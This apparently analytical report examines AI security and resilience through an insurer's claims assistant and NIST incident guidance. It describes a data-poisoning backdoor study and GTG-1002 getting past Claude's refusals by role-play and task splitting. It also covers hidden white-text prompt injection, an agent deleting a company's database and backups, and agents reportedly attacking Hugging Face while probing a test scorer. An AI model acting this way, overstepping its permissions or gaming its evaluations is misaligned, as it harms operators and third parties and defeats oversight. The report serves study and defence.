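The main lesson for buyers is that an advertised success rate, such as a filter stopping 99 per cent of attacks, means little unless the seller also explains who attacked the filter, what they knew about it and how long they had. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a good test cannot prove a defence robust, and can at best show that testers tried very hard to break it and failed.

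Theory also gives reasons to doubt that a fixed defence can be perfect. Hamin and colleagues mention impossibility results that limit how well some widely used defences can work. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which people continuously monitor and update AI systems. An argument of this kind can establish that gaps exist, but the insurer still needs tests like those of Nasr and colleagues to estimate how many there are and how long a fraudster would take to find one.

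### How much poison is enough

Input filters can't help if the weakness is already inside the model. Developers train large models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. For a long time, this volume seemed to offer some protection, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would mean an impractical number of documents.

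Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a certain trigger phrase.

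The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this didn't make the attack less effective. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

The pattern also held when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The insurer fine-tunes its model every month, and it can't rely on a growing training set to protect it from this attack.

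The figure of 250 may not generalize. The backdoors were simple, and gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. A backdoor that makes an agent perform a particular harmful action might require more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The largest model they trained is also small by current standards, though the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant over a wide range of model sizes.

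The result still affects how developers should vet data. Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents and an attack needs 250 to get through. An attacker who can't tell which ones will pass has to plant 25,000, which takes much more work and is much easier to notice. But if he can test his documents against the filter first, he may need little more than 250. Developers can make such attacks harder by keeping the filter private, preferring sources that few people can edit, and limiting how many documents they accept from any one source.

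### Two designs over a year

Since prevention is imperfect, an organisation has to decide how to split its budget between prevention and recovery. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two designs for the claims assistant. Design A has better defences, and design B recovers faster. Over a year, the insurer expects 100 attack attempts and six other failures, such as outages at the model provider. Every successful attack interrupts the service and leaks some files. The numbers are illustrative.

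| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 99% | 90% |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 10 |
| Other failures | 6 | 6 |
| Time to restore service | 72 hours | 2 hours |
| Total outage | 7 × 72 = 504 hours | 16 × 2 = 32 hours |
| Leaks | 1 | 10 |

Design B has more than twice as many interruptions as design A but loses only 32 hours, compared with 504 for A. Attacks cause only one of A's seven interruptions, so its strong defences do not prevent the 432 hours lost to the other six.

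To compare the outages with the leaks, let L be the number of hours of outage that would be as bad as one leak. Design A's total harm is then equivalent to 504 + L hours of outage, and design B's to 32 + 10L. The two are equal when 9L = 472, so A is better only if one leak is worse than about 52 hours of outage. If an hour of outage costs the insurer $2,000, A is better only if a leak costs more than about $105,000. Leaking a few repair invoices would probably cost less than that, and leaking several thousand medical reports would probably cost more.

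The break-even point depends heavily on A's recovery time. If the insurer could cut it from 72 hours to 24, A would lose 168 hours a year and would be the better choice if a leak did more harm than about 15 lost hours. A company with strong defences may therefore gain more from rehearsing its recovery than from buying another filter.

It also depends on whether A does stop 99 per cent of attacks. If the seller measured this with a fixed list of old attacks, adaptive attackers may succeed much more often. If A stopped only 90 per cent of their attacks, it would leak files ten times, just like B, and lose 1,152 hours. A would then be the worse system, even though the insurer had paid for better defences.

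The calculation treats every leak as equally harmful, which is reasonable if each one exposes different customers. It works badly for a single secret, such as a model's weights, because the first theft does most of the damage. In that case the insurer, or more likely its model provider, should estimate the chance that the secret stays safe for the year. If each of the 100 attempts independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding against design A, the chance of keeping the secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, whereas design B almost certainly loses it.

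A defence would have to stop 99.95 per cent of attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret through 100 of them. Given the record of published defences, it would be unwise to plan on that. If the owner reduces exposure so that only five attempts a year reach the defence, stopping 99 per cent of them gives the same 95 per cent chance over the year. Reducing exposure can therefore protect the most valuable secrets to a level that better filters probably won't reach.

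### Losses that stay lost

Most of the damage from an outage stops when the service returns, although a family that needed money for a tarpaulin on Monday may have a ruined ceiling by Thursday. After damage to integrity, staff can usually restore a trusted state and correct the wrong payments, though this may take weeks. Restoring a trusted state does not bring back confidentiality, because somebody else still has the information.

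If a thief steals a password, the insurer can issue a new one and the old one becomes useless, but a customer can't replace her medical history. Even if the thief promises to delete the reports in return for a ransom, nobody can check whether he kept a copy.

The provider of a stolen model can train another one, but the thief's copy keeps working and the provider can't update it. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, yet it may remain just as useful for fraud. Prevention therefore matters far more for confidentiality than for availability, and an organisation that focuses its spending almost entirely on fast recovery is relying on having few secrets worth stealing.

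The insurer could instead use design B only for ordinary claims and keep medical reports in a separate system that the assistant can't reach and only a handful of authorised staff can use. The ten successful attacks a year would then expose repair invoices and photos of dented doors. Injury claims would take longer, because handlers would process them without the assistant.

Defenders of a recovery-centred approach can reply that responding to a theft still limits the harm, even if it can't undo the loss. Li and Zhu criticise older designs that concentrated on a network's boundary and left its internal systems poorly protected against anyone who got in. Staff who notice an intruder early can stop him before he reaches the most valuable files.

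The reply can even reverse the comparison between A and B. Suppose an intruder copies 1,000 files an hour until staff cut him off, which takes as long as restoring the service. Design A's one successful attack leaks 72,000 files, while B's ten leak 2,000 each, or 20,000 in total. B would then be better for confidentiality too, despite ten times as many break-ins. In practice, staff can often cut off an intruder long before they restore the service, so A may leak fewer files than this. Even so, the number of leaks alone is a poor measure of how much an organisation has lost.

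Cutting off an intruder is harder when an agent is involved. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed agents with access to many tools and connected services, for which isolating one machine may not be enough. The workshop report calls for more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on an agent's permissions. If someone takes control of the claims assistant, the insurer should be able to cancel the assistant's access to the document store, the email account and the payment tool at once, without first working out which server it runs on.

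A quick response also helps the people whose data leaked. If the insurer promptly tells customers that a thief has their bank details, they can warn their banks and be suspicious of callers who know too much about their claims. The warning doesn't make the details secret again, but it can prevent some of the fraud.

How much data a response can save depends largely on how long the theft takes. If copying a model's weights takes 46 days, the provider has a good chance of noticing in time, although Li and Zhu point out that low-volume outgoing traffic may hide a theft. Copying a large archive of medical reports may take hours, so a well-rehearsed team could save most of it, but copying a single report takes less than a second, which leaves no time to respond.

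## Misuse and unexpected use

Misuse is harmful use of a working system by someone who has access to it. For example, an employee with a valid login could have a claims assistant write fraudulent claims. Blocking the assistant's access to medical reports would not stop her, because she doesn't need them. Unexpected use is use that the designers did not foresee, whether or not the user means harm.

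NIST puts both misuse and unexpected use under resilience without explaining why, but its definitions suggest a reason. Its description of security covers unauthorised access and use, so it leaves out harm done by people who have permission to use the system. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might do, either. Unlike a payroll program, the model behind the claims assistant can also translate a letter, write a poem or describe a burst pipe that never happened. Designers can't block uses they haven't thought of, so the system has to cope with them when they occur.

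Checking where the training data came from doesn't help much either, because a model trained only on honest claims is very good at imitating them.

### A fraud with a valid login

Suppose the employee has the assistant write 12 accounts of water damage over three months, and her friends submit them as claims for $4,000 each. The insurer pays $48,000 before an investigator notices how similar the accounts are.

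Nobody has stolen information or altered the model or its documents. The assistant has been available throughout, and the number of claims processed per hour has not dropped. Once the insurer discovers the fraud, it can cancel the employee's login, try to recover the money and call the police. It has nothing to restore, because the version of the assistant from before the first fraud would write the same letters for the next dishonest employee.

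"Return to normal function" applies to this case only if normal function includes not harming others. The insurer could define the assistant's function as helping staff with genuine claims without helping anyone cheat. Under that definition, the 12 letters are failures, and the system has recovered when the assistant stops writing such letters or they no longer lead to payments.

An insurer that wants its assistant to avoid "harming others" has to list specific harms, such as fraud, threats and the disclosure of private facts. The list can't include every loss, because correctly rejecting a claim also leaves a family worse off. The insurer also needs a baseline, but its records don't identify successful frauds because they look like honest claims.

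The assistant can't detect the harm from the text alone, because an honest customer might describe a real flooded kitchen in exactly the same words. The useful changes are therefore mostly outside the model. The insurer could let the assistant draft text only for an open claim, have a second handler approve each payment, and send someone to look at a random share of the houses. These measures belong to the AI system if it is defined broadly enough to include its users. By that definition, the system wasn't fully intact, because one of its users was dishonest.

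### Broken rules as unauthorised use

The insurer could instead treat the fraud as a security matter. Its rules allow staff to use the assistant only for genuine claims, so the employee had permission to log in but not to use it for fraud. On this view, her use was unauthorised and therefore a security matter. The attack taxonomy by Hamin and colleagues supports this view by listing misuse among attackers' objectives.

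Treating misuse as a security problem has practical advantages. Security teams already deal with dishonest insiders, keep logs of who did what and know how to preserve evidence. They also don't need a theory of what counts as harmless function, because they only have to check whether the rules allow an action.

Courts don't always accept that breaking a rule makes access unauthorised. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant had broken his department's rules by looking up a licence plate in a police database for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. The employee could try the same argument, though it wouldn't help her against a charge of fraud.

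A bigger problem is that the system's owner writes the rules that determine what counts as a security incident. If the insurer bans all private use, a claims handler who asks the assistant for a soup recipe causes a security incident. But an employee who uses the assistant to commit fraud doesn't cause one if the insurer forgot to include fraud in its rules.

The table applies both views to four kinds of use.

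| Use | Example at the insurer | Security matter, if broken rules decide | Loss of function, if function includes not harming others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | The assistant refuses to invent a claim, so the employee pretends to be preparing a course for fraud investigators | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful use without a bypass | She asks for a description of water damage and gets it | If the rules forbid it | Yes |
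| Honest use outside the design | A handler asks whether a customer can turn the power back on in a flooded house, and passes on a wrong answer | If the rules forbid such questions | Yes |
| Use by people the designers did not expect | A boy of twelve fills in the claim form for parents who don't speak the language, and accepts a low offer | If the rules require an adult | Yes |

Both views cover the bypass, but the security view is more useful because someone who tricks the assistant once will look for another trick when the first stops working. When the employee gets her letter just by asking, the insurer needs both views. Security staff should investigate her, and someone also has to change what the assistant will draft and for whom.

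The security view works badly for honest users. If the insurer disciplines the handler for asking about the electricity, his colleagues will probably keep quiet about their own mistakes. NIST's account of robustness fits the handler better, since it includes uses that nobody initially anticipated. If the rules require an adult, the boy is an unauthorised user, and the usual security response would be to lock him out. His family needs an interpreter, but this response would leave them with no way to claim.

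The insurer can reasonably use broken rules to help decide whom to hold responsible, but they don't show whether the system handled the use. To judge that, the insurer needs the wider definition of function.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

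People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. These figures come from Anthropic's own analysis of its users' activity.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. A filter that checks one request at a time would probably miss a campaign like this. It would also miss a single description of a wet kitchen, although twelve such descriptions from one login, for houses with no open claim, are much easier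 to notice.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active before the first ban. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

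The organisations that GTG-1002 targeted faced an ordinary security problem. For the handful it breached, recovery involved both security and resilience.

Anthropic's bans and investigation were security work, but there was nothing to restore. Its report mentions no rollback, and an earlier version of Claude would have been no better at detecting the role-play. The campaign tested Anthropic's resilience only if refusing to attack others is part of Claude's function. If it is, GTG-1002 made that function fail, the bans limited the harm, and the new classifiers were meant to restore the function and keep the same trick from working again. Measuring how often the trick still works would show whether the function had recovered, but Anthropic did not publish such a measurement with its account.

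The case also shows why performance is a poor measure of function when the user is hostile. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down, so a more reliable Claude would have done more harm.

Bans are a standard response to misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling accounts, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, which matters because a real security tester may look a lot like GTG-1002. Misuse has continued. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, attaches 37 GTG labels to a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

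### People in crisis who turn to chatbots

Many people who mean no harm use chatbots in ways that can end badly. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a growing number of Americans who turn to general chatbots for mental-health support, although companies don't market them as health technology and governments don't regulate them that way. In one survey NPR cites, 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

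OpenAI had foreseen some of the risks of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 after reports of such use, explains that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. OpenAI seems to have been less prepared for very long conversations. It acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

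OpenAI originally specified one ideal behaviour for all users. As ChatGPT grew, the company added further protections for users it knew to be under 18.

In early September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, the company was testing this routing. The head of ChatGPT explained that the system decides message by message and switches models only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025).

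OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (late October 2025) gives the first figures. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. NPR points out that if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.35 million people.

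Such low percentages make detection difficult. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 with such signs, along with almost 10,000 others. Only about 12 per cent of the flagged users would have been flagged correctly. Rerouting is sensible at this error rate because a user flagged by mistake just gets a slower and more careful answer. Calling the police on the same evidence would do far more damage. OpenAI had decided in August not to refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

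### Evidence on whether the safeguards improved

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 91 per cent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. On a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, its latest models stayed above 95 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and scored them against its own description of a good response. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the scores depend partly on who defines a good response.

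In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. It still calls recognizing slowly emerging risk a difficult, long-term challenge.

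Outside researchers have found big differences in how often AI products respond harmfully to simulated users in crisis. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, among them a teenager and an elderly widow. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with six products, and another model marked the harmful responses. GPT-5.5 received five or more harmful marks in 17 per cent of its conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36 per cent, the companion app Replika in 77 per cent, Grok 4.3 in 83 per cent, and three characters on Character.AI in 85 to 93 per cent. Even the two safest products gave at least one harmful response in nearly half of their conversations.

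GPT-5.4, the model that marked the responses, comes from the same company as one of the products. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may be biased. Such a bias could affect the order of the safest products, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 10 and 90 per cent.

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations but still did badly. The AI company Scale AI found a milder form of the problem when it tested models on 718 dialogues written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that the 25 models recognised distress but offered no useful resources, such as a crisis line, in about 35 per cent of dialogues. Nix (2026) first reported the study in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

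Some of the better systems have more trouble with indirect signs than with explicit ones. GPT-5.5 received five or more harmful marks in 23 per cent of conversations when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in 10 per cent when the user had a plan. Grok and the companion apps did worse with users who had a plan. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that 55 per cent of harmful responses came in the first two stages of a crisis, when people express distress indirectly. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a study in which the non-profit Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It found that current models almost never encourage suicide explicitly, but often still help when a user asks for a story or role-play about their own death.

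There is less good evidence about long conversations. A conversation of 20 turns is short beside the months-long exchange in NPR's story, which fills nearly 1,800 pages. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models over about 50 replies each. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100 per cent at the start to 15–44 per cent at the end. It kept falling even while the simulated user's messages became less harmful, which suggests that the models were building on their own earlier concessions. But that user kept asking for dangerous information, and a person in despair behaves differently. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which uses simulated patients, describes a similar process in which a chatbot gradually becomes too reassuring and takes on a role like a clinician's.

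Refusing to talk to a user at risk of suicide can be unsafe too. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. Recommended clinical practice is the opposite, because a person who feels dismissed may stop looking for help. Graceful degradation for a chatbot therefore means withholding dangerous details while continuing the conversation and helping the person contact someone who can support them.

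None of these tests measures how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. Karthik Sarma, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in Marketplace's *OpenAI promises to add mental health safeguards* (2025) that heavy chatbot use may be a sign of distress, a cause of it, or both. The dispute over younger users also continues. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media gave the product that label after testing it.

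### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI can reroute a conversation and Anthropic can ban an account because people use their models through services the companies control. A developer who releases an open-weight model gives up this control and cannot recall the model, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Salmani and Lewis chose open-weight models for their experiments partly because the weights stay fixed and everything runs locally.

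If the developer of a downloadable model learns that it is helping fraudsters, the developer can publish a better version and take down the old one, but has no more control over copies already downloaded than over stolen ones. The developer can't see what people ask these copies, and it has no accounts to ban. Users can run the model without any separate filter, or fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The licence may forbid fraud, but the developer can't enforce it without first identifying the fraudster.

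Developers still have good reasons to release weights. The insurer could keep using a downloaded model as a trusted state even if the provider retired it. So an open release can make honest users' systems more resilient, though it also makes misuse harder to stop.

Much of the remaining protection has to come from the people and institutions that misuse would harm. NIST's definition of resilience allows for this, because it covers both AI systems and "the ecosystems in which they are deployed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "societal resilience" for society's ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from AI.

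For the insurer, this means using checks that work no matter which model wrote a claim. Suppose it inspects a random 5 per cent of houses, and an inspection always exposes a false claim. A fraudster who submits 20 false claims has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding every inspection (0.95²⁰), and one who submits 50 has an 8 per cent chance. The insurer doesn't need to recognise machine-written text, which may not identify fraud anyway because honest customers use chatbots too.

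GTG-1002's other targets would also need defences that don't depend on the model's developer. Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools for testing networks, which Claude directed. If the group replaced Claude with a capable enough open-weight model, no company could cut off its access. Anthropic sensibly recommends that organisations share information about threats and use AI in their own defence, though it has a commercial interest in the second recommendation because it sells AI.

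Societal resilience shifts costs as well as tasks to others. The insurer's honest customers pay for the inspections through their premiums, while the developer who released the model may pay nothing.

### How far resilience can stretch

If a system's function is defined to include not harming anyone, and the system is defined to include the society around it, then every harm from AI becomes a failure of resilience. Critics can fairly object that "resilience" then loses its meaning. An insurer could no longer use the term to work out what to prepare for, and a developer could call for a more resilient society instead of fixing its own product.

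Much of this also falls under safety, which NIST lists as a separate characteristic. NIST expects AI systems not to endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is unsafe, and the concept of resilience isn't needed to explain why.

But unexpected use often falls outside the conditions anyone has defined. A chatbot may be safe in the 20-message conversations its developer tested and unsafe after 2,000 messages. Resilience also concerns how quickly safety declines beyond the tested range, and whether anyone notices and restores it. OpenAI had this kind of problem in 2025, so the wider use of "resilience" seems justified there.

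The objection is stronger when the system is society as a whole, because society has no agreed baseline, so nobody could tell when it was back to normal. The concept of resilience is useful only if someone can say what the system is, measure its normal function beforehand and recognise when that function has returned. The insurer can do this for fraud. If inspections show that false claims rose from 1 to 3 per cent of those it pays, then fell back to 1 per cent after it changed its checks, it has recovered in the ordinary sense. A hospital or a bank can set its own baseline in the same way.

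## Incidents caused by AI agents, and how response guidance classifies them

Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant only to assess a claim, but it also pays the customer $1,800, even though nobody has misused it. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary key practices for handling such events.

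The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from an "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an agent causes a control incident when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be implicit, so the payment can count as a control incident even if the handler never told the assistant not to pay. If the bank had stopped the transfer, the event would probably have been a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

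The two classes can overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company.

### The same payment with a hidden instruction

An action is "uninstructed" here only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. National Law Review points out that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model therefore count as instructed.

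Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction to pay at once in white text on the customer's repair invoice. The assistant sends the same $1,800 with the same tool, and the payment record looks identical, but the insurer now has a cybersecurity incident because the fraudster directed the payment by attacking the assistant. Without the white text, it has a control incident, provided that $1,800 is "significant". Even then, the insurer would be using a term that the agencies intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

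The definition is harder to apply to a genuine invoice. Many garages print "payment due on receipt" at the bottom. If the assistant treats this as an order and pays, the payment is uninstructed, because neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a fraudster types the same words to trigger a payment, the payment is instructed. The classification therefore depends on what the invoice's author intended, which the insurer can't find in any log.

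A commentator at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes a related criticism in an article the company sponsored. According to a summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, he considers the exclusion of prompt injection hard to apply because responders usually don't know the agent's intent when an incident occurs. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so he thinks they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. This is good advice for the first hour, though BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in it.

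The insurer can often find the cause later by replaying the claim with the payment tool simulated. Suppose the hidden instruction works 30 per cent of the time. The assistant would then pay in about 15 of 50 replays with the original PDF, and it might never pay in 50 replays without the white text, which would be strong evidence of an attack.

Replays are much less informative when there is no hidden instruction. If the assistant makes an unrequested payment in 1 run out of 200, there is a 78 per cent chance that 50 replays will all be normal (0.995⁵⁰). The insurer might wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem or misread the log.

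### NIST's plans for two kinds of guidance

NIST had been working on a broader classification since the spring. At its workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026). "AI under attack" covers compromises of an AI system's security, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that comes from using an AI system, or from its failure, when its security has not been compromised. Their examples range from a criminal who gets help with a bioweapon to a model that invents facts or encourages a user's delusions.

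NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November, summarises the workshop and the agency's next steps. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, last revised in April 2025. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The payment with the hidden instruction would belong in Part A, and the payment without one in Part B. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

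The report also records why participants thought existing procedures might not work for AI. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov adds that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants therefore wanted records of the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But such records may contain sensitive information, and the insurer's would be full of customers' medical details.

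These findings are the views of people at a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST didn't measure how often containment fails or how many incidents investigators can't reproduce.

### How well the classes match security and resilience

The table applies the planned division to events at the insurer. The placements are an interpretation, because NIST has not published a draft of either part.

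| Event | The AI system's part | Likely guidance | Security or resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged price list | Target | Part A | Both |
| Payment with a hidden instruction | Target | Part A | Both |
| Payment without one | Source | Part B | Resilience, using security measures |
| Employee's fraudulent claims | Source | Part B | Disputed |
| Storm | Source, if wrong assessments do harm | Part B | Resilience |
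| Model provider's outage | Neither | Possibly none | Resilience |

Part A corresponds fairly closely to security. Part B doesn't correspond to resilience, because an insurer also needs resilience to recover from the attacks in Part A. Neither part is likely to cover an outage, so an insurer that prepared only for the incidents in the two parts could be unable to process claims when its model provider's servers went down.

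The key practices for control incidents rely heavily on security measures, even though there is no attacker. These include minimal permissions, logs that the agent can't alter, and "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Operators should therefore guard against their own agents much as they would against intruders.

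Under the agencies' scheme, blocking the payment tool during assessments is an ordinary part of preparing for a control incident. This precaution fitted neither security nor resilience when the two were divided by cause and time.

Part B may cover most incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The incidents came from public media reports, which probably miss many thefts that companies kept quiet or never noticed. They also predate today's agents, so the percentage may have changed a lot.

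An agent can also cause an incident that damages its operator's own systems. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May, an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. No attacker was involved, but the company lost the backups it would have needed to recover from an attack, so backups need protection from an organisation's own agents as well as from ransomware.

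### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company suffered an attack with no human attacker from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities.

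For Hugging Face this was a cybersecurity incident. An intruder had entered its systems without authorization, and the first response would have been the same whether the intruder was a criminal, a government or a test. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI had not yet identified its own agents as the likely source. If Hugging Face had needed to know the cause before acting, it would have waited at least a week after the attack ended.

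OpenAI, by contrast, had to contain its own agents. Nobody outside the company had attacked it, so it had no intruder to shut out or stolen password to replace. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

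With so many agents involved, stopping one would have achieved very little. The key practices, published three months later, advise operators to pause similar agents automatically and to check whether they were involved. Operators would also have needed to check the roughly 500 agents that didn't join the attack, since those agents may have read the same messages.

Accounts differ on what the agents were after. The article that Lebanon24 summarises, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes them as seeking solutions to problems they had failed to solve. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was not the primary aim. Protecting the answers better would help if the agents were seeking them, but it might do little about agents that look for ways to influence their score.

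On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

### Restarting agents after a control incident

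The agencies' seventh practice covers this decision and follows the usual recovery sequence of restoring a trusted state and verifying it. The operator rebuilds the agents from verified versions of the model weights, the surrounding software and the tool settings. It fixes or reports any weakness the agents exploited, then checks that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Finally, it records why it decided to restart and what risk it has accepted.

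The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the claims assistant's new controls don't stop the $1,800 payment in a replay, the insurer isn't ready to reopen. Stopping it is only limited evidence that the insurer is ready, because the assistant might make the next unrequested payment in a different way.

Training adds another difficulty because a model may learn from the incident. If breaking a rule led to a high score, further training on that result could make the model more likely to break rules. Punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the Hugging Face attack to training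 that had rewarded such behaviour. If they are right, the model was probably not in a trusted state even the day before the attack.

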